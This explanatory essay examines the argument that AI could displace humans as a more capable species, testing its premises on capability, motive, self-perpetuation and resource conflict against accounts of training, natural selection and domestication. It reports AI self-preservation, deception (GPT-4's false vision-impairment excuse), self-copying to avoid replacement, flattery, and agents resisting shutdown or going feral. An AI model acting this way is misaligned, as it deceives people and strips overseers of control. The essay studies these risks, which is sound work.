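# How trained AI systems differ from a rival evolved species, and what the differences do to arguments that AI will displace humans

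## The displacement argument and the differences between AI systems and species

The displacement argument, also called the "second-species argument" or the "gorilla problem", is a common argument that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. It holds that humans came to control the planet, and drove many other species extinct, because they were more capable than those species. AI systems more capable than humans could therefore take control in turn, or drive humans extinct. Critics answer that an AI system is not a species, because people design and train it, it does not reproduce on its own, and it has no evolutionary past that could have given it a fear of death or an urge to hold territory.

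Both sides could be partly right. The argument has several premises, and some of them may need evolutionary competition while others stand without it.

### The main statements

The gorilla version of the displacement argument comes from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future" except the one humans allow them. The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" once they share the world with machines far more intelligent than they are.

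Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the second-species argument its name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Ngo argues that human intelligence gives us more control over the world than any other species has, because it lets us build complex societies and advanced technology. He expects AIs to eventually surpass humans at the tasks that give us this control. If they do not want to obey, humanity "might become only Earth's second most powerful" species. He divides the argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want; and the AIs would gain control of humanity's future. He defends only the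 view that there is a significant chance of all this happening without a concerted effort to prevent it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the argument in two lines in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). The premise is that "AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans", and the conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but keeps it as an intuition pump, along with the advice that chimpanzees "should be careful about inventing humans". He also compares AGIs to aliens on their way to Earth, but grants that the comparison has a weakness, which is also a good part of the critics' case, in that "we get to build the aliens in question".

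A fuller version appears in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page whose primary author is the researcher Katja Grace ("x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). In this version, humans are dominant in the sense that they tend to get their way when they and other animals want to use the same land, and this is because humans are cognitively more capable. The argument is that AI will overtake humans in cognitive ability, so humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. The step about land is the only place in these statements of the argument where something definite happens to the weaker party, namely that someone else uses the place where it lives. A shorter version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, leaves out the land and adds coordination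 to the abilities that made humans dominant.

People still describe AI as a species. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, warned of "a new artificial species of superintelligences", in a post reported in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He was describing the case where companies manage to control their systems, which then obey a handful of people. He used "species" to mean a new and very powerful kind of being, without implying a contest for survival.

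### Four premises

To get from "more capable" to "humans lose", the argument needs four premises:

1. The capability premise: greater cognitive ability is what gives one kind of being power over another.
2. The motive premise: AI systems would be disposed to seek survival, resources or control.
3. The persistence premise: AI systems could keep themselves running and multiply without human consent or labour.
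4. The conflict premise: what AI systems would use or change is something humans need.

In the gorilla story, the last three premises seem to need no argument, because early humans obviously wanted to live, fed themselves and had children without help from gorillas, and wanted some of the same land. For AI, each premise needs its own support. Ngo argues for the motive premise in his claims about goals. The land-use step is a small instance of the conflict premise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not separate motive from conflict when he said, in a remark that AI Impacts reproduces, that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, "they are going to have conflict".

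Persistence gets the least attention in the short statements, but it appears in wider debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of inference. Seven chains, from six speakers, end with AI as a "successor species", and they include a step in which AI systems either copy themselves and operate independently or simply count as the next stage of development. Only two chains, both from one speaker, derive AI dominance from evolutionary and competitive selection. These counts are very small, but they suggest that people can compare AI to a species without having a Darwinian struggle in mind.

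The sections that follow test each of the four premises.

### How AI systems are made

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects the next. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from more or less random values and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. The finished weights determine what the model does, so anyone who copies them has copied the model.

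The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main rounds of training for a language model. In the first, called pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and the model learns to predict how the text continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

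Post-training then turns the result into something people can use. Developers may train the model further on examples from a single field, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which good outputs get a positive signal and bad ones a negative signal. The signal may reflect human preferences or an automatic check on a mathematical answer or a piece of code. The algorithm uses this signal, usually called "reward", to adjust the weights again; the model does not receive anything it could enjoy or save up. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

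A model alone turns an input into an output. An AI agent combines a model with software that lets it act, such as memory, a web browser, control of a computer, and a loop in which the model plans, uses a tool, takes in the result and plans again. A user often gives the agent its goal in ordinary language. Because agents act with less supervision, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

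### Three differences

The objection that AI systems are not a species contains three separate claims, and they do not all hit the same premise.

One difference is that people design and train AI systems, whereas nobody chose the traits of early humans. People choose a system's architecture, its training data and the behaviour that training reinforces, and they decide whether to release the system or change it. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the prospects of advanced AI, compares this to breeding domestic animals, such as cattle for docility and dogs for work and companionship. This difference is an objection to the motive premise, because if people pick the traits, they can pick systems that do not seek control.

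How much this difference weakens the displacement argument depends on how well developers can select for the traits they want. They design the training, which then produces the weights. AI Impacts says, under another of its ten arguments, that developers push random systems towards desired behaviour without understanding the resulting mechanisms. Ngo thinks existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks goes further and claims that AI development is itself a case of natural selection, which would make the difference much smaller.

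Another difference is that AI systems do not reproduce independently, which is an objection to the persistence premise. An organism makes its offspring out of what it eats, whereas a new copy of a model needs a machine that people build, power and repair. Drexler says that reproduction is necessary for organisms but optional for AI, since people can construct and copy AI systems from outside. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the danger of evolving AI depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

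Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, denies that AI systems and species differ in this respect. In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he defines a species as something that can preserve its complexity and copy itself, and says that AI can obviously copy itself. But this could mean only self-replication in the narrow sense, where an AI system starts a working copy of itself on another existing machine. Tegmark also imagines robots that clear land, build factories and make more robots. Such AI would be self-sufficient, able to last and grow without human labour. The full persistence premise requires this self-sufficiency, which is much harder to achieve than copying a file.

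The remaining difference is that AI systems lack evolved drives. An evolved drive is a lasting disposition, such as fear of death, that exists because ancestors who had it left more offspring. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich identify self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources as the drives typical of evolved creatures. Drexler observes that an AI system's own persistence is not part of its training objective, so training does not by default organise everything else around survival. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry attributes much of the confusion to the word "goal", which people use both for the fixed drives of animals and for something quite different in AI systems. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun base their well-known objection to fears of AI takeover on the lack of evolved drives.

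This is also an objection to the motive premise. It removes one reason to believe the premise, but others might remain. A system could seek survival or resources as an instrumental goal, meaning only as a way to reach some other goal. It could also learn to seek them from its training text, which is full of people who want to go on living and to gain power. Drexler accepts both possibilities. He argues that dangerous motives depend on how people build and use AI, and that his opponents have more to prove, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent while he need only show that some designs do not. That may be fair against people who call disaster inevitable, but Ngo claims only a significant chance of it without effort to prevent it, and the existence of safe designs does not settle whether everyone will use them.

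None of the three differences directly affects the conflict premise. In Tegmark's example, robots plan to cover California with data centers, which would harm the people who live there whether or not the robots evolved.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranks his four claims by confidence, taking each as conditional on the ones before it. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and least confident in the motive premise, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He admits that his arguments about goals "might have been too reliant on anthropomorphism", though he adds that nobody knows how to reason about generally intelligent systems without some of it. He also concedes that human success depended on "our relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as on intelligence. If humans displaced other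 species through both, their history doesn't show what intelligence does without the drive, and the motive premise needs support from something other than the comparison with gorillas.

### Objections to the capability premise

Critics also dispute the capability premise. Their objections concern the link between intelligence and power in general, so they would apply equally to an AI that had evolved.

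AI Impacts lists several objections to the premise that greater cognitive abilities bring dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. A defender can reply that ability matters only above some threshold, which humans alone have crossed, but then the premise rests on a single case. "Cognitive abilities" is also a very broad term. A calculator is better at sums than any human and has no power over anyone, so a defender has to specify which abilities count.

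A deeper objection is that human dominance may owe less to individual minds than to culture, the human capacity to communicate and to store what earlier people learned in customs, writing and tools. If so, a single brilliant machine might be no more formidable than a brilliant person alone in a forest. The objection is less reassuring about existing AI systems, because models learn from a large part of the written record during pre-training, and copies of a model can work together. Ngo expects replication and cultural learning among AGIs to matter for this reason. This is a good objection to the premise as usually worded, but a defender can answer much of it by referring to groups instead of individual minds.

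AI Impacts adds a comparison with countries in its shorter list. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually gained independence. This is evidence against assuming that superior ability leads straight to extinction. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that humans could lose control, since colonised peoples did lose control, often for generations.

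The writer Mike Brock (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. He says the gorilla comparison gives the listener a picture of helplessness but does not establish which capacities would put humans in that position. Anyone who argues that AI would make humans helpless has to say what the machine would be able to do and why doing it would give the machine power over humans who fight back.

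*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises the possibility that general intelligence eventually harms a species' chances of survival, because the dangers it creates outweigh its advantages. If so, human success so far is weak evidence that intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. The paper does not present this as a reason to worry less about AI, since even a well-aligned superintelligence might change its surroundings with consequences it could not predict, and so endanger both humans and itself.

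## How training differs from natural selection as a source of motives

Critics of the motive premise argue that natural selection gave animals their drives, and that AI systems come out of a different process. Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* concludes that nobody should expect instincts for self-preservation or selfishness in AI systems unless people let those systems evolve through blind natural selection. (HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills crew members who plan to disconnect it.) This follows only if training differs from natural selection in whatever gave animals their drives, and if nothing else about training can lead to the same behaviour. The first condition has much better support than the second.

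### What each process changes, and by what rule

The usual training algorithm for neural networks is gradient descent. Developers first choose a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model is doing. In pre-training, for example, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The algorithm then changes the weights by this rule, over and over:

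θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

θ (theta) is the full list of the model's weights, t counts the steps, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The learning rate η (eta) is a small number that developers choose. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a weight's entry in the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. In practice, the algorithm estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which is why it is commonly called "stochastic gradient descent".

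Natural selection has a simple rule too, if offspring reliably inherit the trait in question:

p′ = p × w / w̄

Let p be the share of the population that has a trait in this generation, and p′ the share in the next. If carriers leave w offspring on average and the whole population averages w̄, then p′ = pw/w̄. Suppose 10 percent of a population has the trait, and the average carrier leaves 1.1 offspring for every one left by the average non-carrier. About 10.9 percent of the next generation will have the trait, and after a hundred generations more than 99.9 percent will. The value of w comes from counting the offspring that carriers actually leave, and nobody sets it.

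Gradient descent and natural selection are more alike than they look. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a handful of assumptions, gradient descent is the limiting behaviour of evolution, because the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in a neural network, produces the same update far more efficiently. So a critic can't base much of an argument on the mathematical form of the update. The important difference for motives is that training optimizes a score that people chose, while natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants.

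| | Gradient descent | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The weights of a model, which the algorithm moves in a computed direction | Inherited traits, which differ between individuals because of mutation and the mixing of parents' genes |
| What is kept | The adjusted weights, which carry something over from every earlier step | The traits of individuals that left descendants |
| Who sets the criterion | Developers, through the loss, the data and the reward | Nobody; leaving more copies is the criterion |
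| Is the individual's own continuation at stake? | No, though an agent in training may have to keep running until its task ends | Yes, for as long as survival adds descendants |

Even in animals, natural selection favors survival only as a means to reproduction. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. But an animal that dies before it breeds leaves no offspring, so nearly all species have strong dispositions to stay alive at least until they breed.

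### Drexler's argument

Drexler makes the fullest version of the critics' case in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025), which he revised two months later as *The Resource Frame*. He starts from the principle that "what selects determines what survives". Every organism alive today comes from an unbroken chain of physical copying that goes back billions of years. Any ancestor that failed to maintain itself would have broken the chain, so self-preservation had to be in place before any other ability could be useful.

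Drexler finds selection at four levels in machine learning. The training algorithm keeps parameters (the weights) that reduce the loss. Researchers keep architectures (network designs) that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. Unlike in natural selection, the test at every level is whether the result does its job, not whether a particular system stayed in existence. Companies also withdraw whole models that customers don't want, which is a kind of selection among systems, but there too the people who run the company decide.

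Drexler adds that it is often unclear what "the system" would be. Many products combine dozens of models, which the software starts for a brief task and then stops. In what he calls fleet learning, many copies of a deployed system pool their experience and receive the same updates. Knowledge and skill carry over from one update to the next without any single entity having to last.

Drexler concludes that the default is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He contrasts foundational drives, which organise everything in an organism, with "contingent agency", meaning goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour that arises from particular choices in training, design or use. Developers can change those choices. The essay's first title suggested a stronger conclusion, and the revised version lists claims that Drexler does not make.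 The first is that AI systems cannot behave in goal-directed ways, and he writes that they "can and do".

This seems right as an answer to anyone who thinks intelligence alone leads to a will to live, but it proves less about what training produces. The loss for predicting text has no term for arithmetic either, yet models learn some arithmetic because it helps them predict text that contains sums. Training can produce a disposition that nobody wrote into the objective whenever that disposition goes along with a lower loss or a higher reward. So even if self-preservation is missing from the objective, we still have to ask whether training on that objective would produce it.

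### Imitation of human text

Evolved human drives can influence language models because people wrote most of the text that the models learn from. Drexler calls this route the "Mimicry Channel". To predict text well, a model has to predict what frightened, ambitious or vengeful people write, so it learns how such people reason and what they do next, and it can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them. Evolution therefore influences the model indirectly, through its effect on the people who wrote the training data.

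Pre-training enables a model to play many characters. Post-training makes one of them, usually a helpful assistant, the model's default. It doesn't necessarily remove the others, and an unusual prompt can bring one out.

Imitation can look like scheming, as in a famous story about GPT-4. Unable to solve a captcha (a visual puzzle that keeps bots off websites), the model hired a human worker online and falsely told him that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports details from the transcripts that the popular version omits. Researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and nudged it when it lost track. The model did make up the excuse about its eyesight, but the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight, so this was also a likely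 thing for a "Mary Brown" to write.

Quanta Magazine finds equally heavy prompting behind another well-known story, about a chatbot that copied itself to avoid replacement. The transcripts weaken both stories as evidence of a will to survive, but they don't show how models behave in shutdown tests with less prompting. They therefore don't justify Quanta's conclusion that today's systems show no evidence of such a will.

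Boudry has a more principled reason to discount this kind of behaviour. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, even if the deceiver is a moth that doesn't understand what the false eyes on its wings do. A deployed language model has no such stake, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In Boudry's view it therefore shows only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of romance. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo describes what a real stake would require. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them and whose body overheats when it does, so that everything it does affects whether it can go on. Such a robot would care about itself first and its owner's tasks second, and might well refuse a task such as going to Mars.

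Di Paolo and Boudry may both be right about what it takes to want something, but an imitated power grab would harm people just as much as one driven by a real desire for power. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who rejects the idea that AI systems have a survival instinct, says in the same article that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

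How long the imitation lasts matters more for the displacement argument. Drexler says that learned patterns, unlike foundational drives, depend on context and that developers can modify them. A character that appears in only one conversation can't carry out a plan that takes years. This limits the imitation route, but the limit is weaker if the context stays the same, for instance when an agent works for months under the same instructions and with a memory of its earlier work.

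### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Reinforcement learning could produce some of the same behaviour without any human example to copy. In its simplest form, the rule is:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η R ∇log P(a)

During training, the model attempts a task by taking a series of actions, and the attempt receives a reward. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's weights to make those actions more likely, and the size of the reward determines how far the weights move. If the reward is positive, everything the model did in the attempt becomes more likely, including steps that made no difference. Over many attempts, the actions that tend to come before high rewards increase most in probability.

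An agent might be trained to write a large program over many hours and rewarded only if the program works at the end. Some attempts succeed because the agent reserved extra computing time, kept a password it needed later, or found a way to continue after an interruption. Training strengthens those habits along with good programming, even though nobody rewarded the agent for gathering resources or staying switched on. A habit only has to accompany success to be strengthened, so the agent doesn't have to work out that resources would be useful, as it would if it sought them as an instrumental goal. The length of the task matters because an agent that answers a single maths question has little to gather and no interruption to avoid.

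Drexler answers, in a note to *The Resource Frame*, that people specify the goals in reinforcement learning, and that a system that learned to win a game did not learn to want to play often, or to play at all. Reward only adjusts the weights, so this kind of training gives no particular reason to expect a system to crave reward. But a system can form a habit of gathering resources *within* a task without such a craving, and Drexler himself lists reinforcement learning among the ways that self-preserving behaviour can arise.

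This route also limits Boudry's point about deception. He is right that a deployed model with fixed weights gains nothing by fooling people. During training, however, a trick that fools the grader raises the reward, and the update then makes the trick more common. This is still a feedback loop, although it spreads a habit rather than an organism.

Training still differs greatly from evolution in how much of life the pressure covers. An animal's reproduction depends on everything that happens to it until it breeds, so its drives have to work in every season and situation. An agent that trains on ten-hour tasks gets no reward for anything that happens in the eleventh hour. Its habits may or may not carry over to longer periods, and the update rule doesn't determine which. Developers can also penalise a habit once they notice it. My imaginary programmer is mathematically possible, but only experiments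 can show how often anything like it happens.

### Goals that depart from the intended ones

Training can also miss its target, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it nearly always will. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses squirrels as an example. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that hoarding helps them survive the winter and breed. Planning for winter would require a sophisticated brain, whereas selection could easily produce a bare urge to hoard, which worked well enough. The urge is crude, and a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover upwards of 70 percent of the nuts they hide. The human taste for sugar has a similar history. Sweetness went along with nutrition when food was scarce, but the taste for it now leads people to eat things that harm them.

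Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They point to models that flatter their users. Developers wanted helpful answers, but training often reinforced answers that pleased people, and the data did not clearly separate "do what is helpful" from "do what makes the human say it is helpful". They conclude that AI developers play the role of natural selection rather than that of an engineer.

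*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the step from evolution to training "barely justified", and objects in particular to the claim that AI systems will end up with alien preferences no matter how people train them. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gives a technical reason for doubt. Gradient descent makes a separate correction to every weight inside the model, and Pope argues that this controls the outcome better than a process that responds only to results, even if the person training the model doesn't understand how it works. This is a good reply to the squirrel example, where genes changed by blind trial, but a weaker reply to the flattery example, because if two goals earn the same score on all the training data, correcting the model more precisely towards a high score does not select the right goal.

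Flattery is evidence that learned behaviour can depart from what developers intended. Drexler also expects such departures, and his main worry is that selection for pleasing people will produce systems that harm them, as social media algorithms already do. But flattering people is not the same as wanting to survive or take control. To get from a strange goal to the motive premise, Yudkowsky and Soares still need the argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to seek resources, and that argument has to be judged separately.

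They also grant that the two processes differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the same supplement, says that love and friendship arose in humans because of conditions that gradient descent lacks, such as having to cooperate, compete and find mates in bands of hunter-gatherers. If AI systems lack the fear of death because they did not evolve, as the critics infer, they may lack built-in affection for the same reason. The absence of evolution then removes a reason to expect kindness as well as a reason to expect hostility, though the imitation of human text could bring back some of both.

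### Whether human evolution is evidence about training

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution tells us nothing about whether AI will take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Some people who expect disaster treat human history as a precedent for such a turn. They say evolution "trained" humans to spread their genes, yet humans use contraception and rapidly surpassed everything evolution had produced before.

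Pope's argument, which also appears under the title *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, starts from the difference between genes, which change a little with each generation, and brains, which learn throughout life. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every genetic one. In most species, death then wipes out what the brain learned, but human culture saved some of it. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The sudden jump in human abilities came from removing this bottleneck. AI developers don't have this bottleneck, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and don't throw away billions of steps of learning for each adjustment.

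Pope treats motives similarly. Each person's brain learns from scratch in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs on different data. It is no surprise that they want different things. Their differences aren't an example of one trained system changing its behaviour after release, although people usually describe humans as having trained in the ancestral environment and then misbehaved in the modern one. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because "insane space clowns" fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from that company's failure except to avoid using landmines.

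Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that evolution does provide evidence about AI. He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried above all to spread their genes, everyone would take that as good news about AI. What actually happened must therefore be at least slightly bad news.

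Human evolution supports the hypothesis that powerful optimisation processes *in general* tend to produce minds that escape their original target only so far as humans like us are more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the peculiar two-level structure of evolution would have produced humans like us anyway, they are about equally probable either way, and the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one. Mowshowitz's thought experiment shows whether the ratio is above or below one, but not by how much. That depends on how sure we are that Pope has the right explanation, and there is some room for doubt. Young animals of many species learn by watching their parents, so some learning already passed between generations before humans existed, and human culture may have needed something more to get started.

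Mowshowitz's point about motives seems to me the better one. If Pope is right that values depend on each new learner's data and conditions, then the values of future AI systems will depend on the details of how companies train them, and companies keep changing those details. So Pope's account removes the precedent for disaster, but it gives no precedent for expecting these systems to be safe.

In comparisons with AI training, evolution may correspond better to the developer who chooses the architecture and reward than to gradient descent. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes takes this view in an answer to a question from CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*. He says that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's layout and its reward function, and that the algorithm then learns within a lifetime. He notes that others, such as the psychologist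 Steven Pinker, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Pain and hunger are part of the reward function that a human baby is born with. No developer has to give an AI system an equivalent, but one could do so by accident, by training it on long tasks that fail whenever the system stops running.

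## Whether AI development is itself natural selection

Companies train many AI models, copy and build on the ones that succeed, and drop the rest. This process might count as natural selection, even though a single training run lacks the struggle for existence that gave animals their drives. If it does, it could give AI systems the drives that critics say they lack. Boudry and Friederich trace the idea to 1863, soon after Darwin published his theory, when the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

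### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's argument

Natural selection does not require DNA, or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the most influential definition in 1970, with three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
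3. Heritability: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

Natural selection cannot start if any one of these conditions is missing. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves, and some spread much further than others, but the copies are identical, so no new variants arise for selection to favour.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competing AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. The systems differ, some do better than others, and companies keep and copy the features of the successful ones. He adds the premise that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means pursuing one's own interests with little regard for humans. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if nobody designs them to be.

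Hendrycks tells a story to show how this could happen. Companies give AI agents goals such as designing a car or running a marketing campaign. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent tends to win because it has the additional option of breaking the law whenever that is profitable and safe. Overseers stop checking agents that have made no mistakes for months, and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Agents that persuade people never to switch them off stay in use for longer. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, perhaps several generations in a few minutes, and the original designers' intentions no longer matter.

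Animals sometimes evolve to help others, mostly relatives or partners that help them in return. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people from AI systems that surpass them at everything. He also doubts that one responsible developer could prevent the outcome, because less scrupulous developers would outcompete it.

The step from competition to selfishness is weak. Lewontin's conditions imply that traits which lead to more copies will spread, but not which traits those are. An agent that breaks the law may cost its owner a large fine, and most buyers would think an agent they can't switch off is a bad product. Hendrycks's argument requires selfish traits to be profitable often enough to outweigh the fines and lost sales. That is plausible in businesses where misconduct is profitable and hard to detect, but we can't learn from a story how much of the economy is like that.

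### AI development as domestication

Sheep on a farm also meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, some leave more lambs than others, and the lambs resemble their parents. Yet breeding hasn't made sheep try to take control from farmers. Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's definition is too broad to support Hendrycks's conclusion, and they replace it with a finer classification by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

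Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are the features that make a population a better or worse example of the process. These features include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how far their success depends on their own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes in a trait lead to small changes in success. Most animal populations are clear examples. Slime moulds, which have no sharp divide between generations, are more marginal, and so are empires, which grow and compete without really having offspring.

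Boudry and Friederich also place AI development towards the margins of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent tangle instead of branching like a family tree. Developers can replace a whole design at once, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Above all, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and the more foresight guides a process, the less it resembles blind selection.

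Tangled descent doesn't make evolution harmless. Bacteria also pass genes between unrelated lineages, and this is one way that antibiotic resistance spreads. Foresight is a more reassuring difference, but it helps only if the people who have it want safe systems and can predict which ones are safe. Boudry and Friederich also expect that self-improving AI systems may one day supply the foresight, which would make the process less blind but give humans no more control over it.

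Boudry and Friederich call evolution under human guidance domestication. Boudry explains in an article for Human Progress that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam. Dog breeders select ruthlessly against aggression, and a dog that attacks a person is usually killed or at least kept from breeding. People did breed pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression, but toward other animals rather than their owners. So fierce selection can produce gentle animals if breeders want them. Boudry and Friederich think a ruthless market could favour docile AI in the same way, because companies, customers and regulators all prefer systems that do as people ask.

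Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If superintelligent AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection would favour those that were best at staying alive and eliminating competitors, and these would resist anyone who tried to switch them off. If Boudry and Friederich are right, evolution produces dangerous motives only after humans have lost control of copying, so anyone who uses evolution to support the motive premise must first establish part of the persistence premise. They don't need all of it, because software can spread without being self-sufficient, as computer viruses do.

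### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without such control. These correspond to domestication and going feral. They claim there only that evolvable AI "may soon emerge", a weaker claim than Hendrycks makes about the present.

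The three authors expect danger well before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. The announcement also argues briefly for the conflict premise: AI systems and people share resources, so AI that replicates efficiently will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. This argument is incomplete, because programs that spread through computers compete mainly for processing time and electricity, and the announcement doesn't specify how much they would have to take before anyone's survival was at risk.

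*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* is Boudry's long reply to the April paper, which he also condensed into a letter to PNAS. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but denies that it is close. The April paper claims that some methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people choose the coding tests that decide which of these agents have offspring. Nobody sets such tests in Tierra, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory.

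The essay also addresses the objection that domestication requires central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and many people then decide which versions spread. The April paper compares this to ecology rather than farming. Boudry thinks it is still farming, with many farmers. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without a central plan, and because they wanted different things, they produced great variety instead of one dominant type. If criminals select AI for its usefulness in attacks, or platforms select it for holding people's attention, the harm comes from what the criminals or platforms want, not from blind evolution.

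This seems right about the origin of the harm, but it is less comforting about what could happen later. A reader's comment under the essay notes that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors, such as tail-wagging. An AI system that escaped would likewise start with the traits its developers had given it. If they had trained it to evade detection, it would already be good at that when it escaped.

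Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the letter in *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS on 2 July. They argue that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because people can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. They add that deception gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them gain the ability to replicate. They also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that people shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible damage includes the collapse of society.

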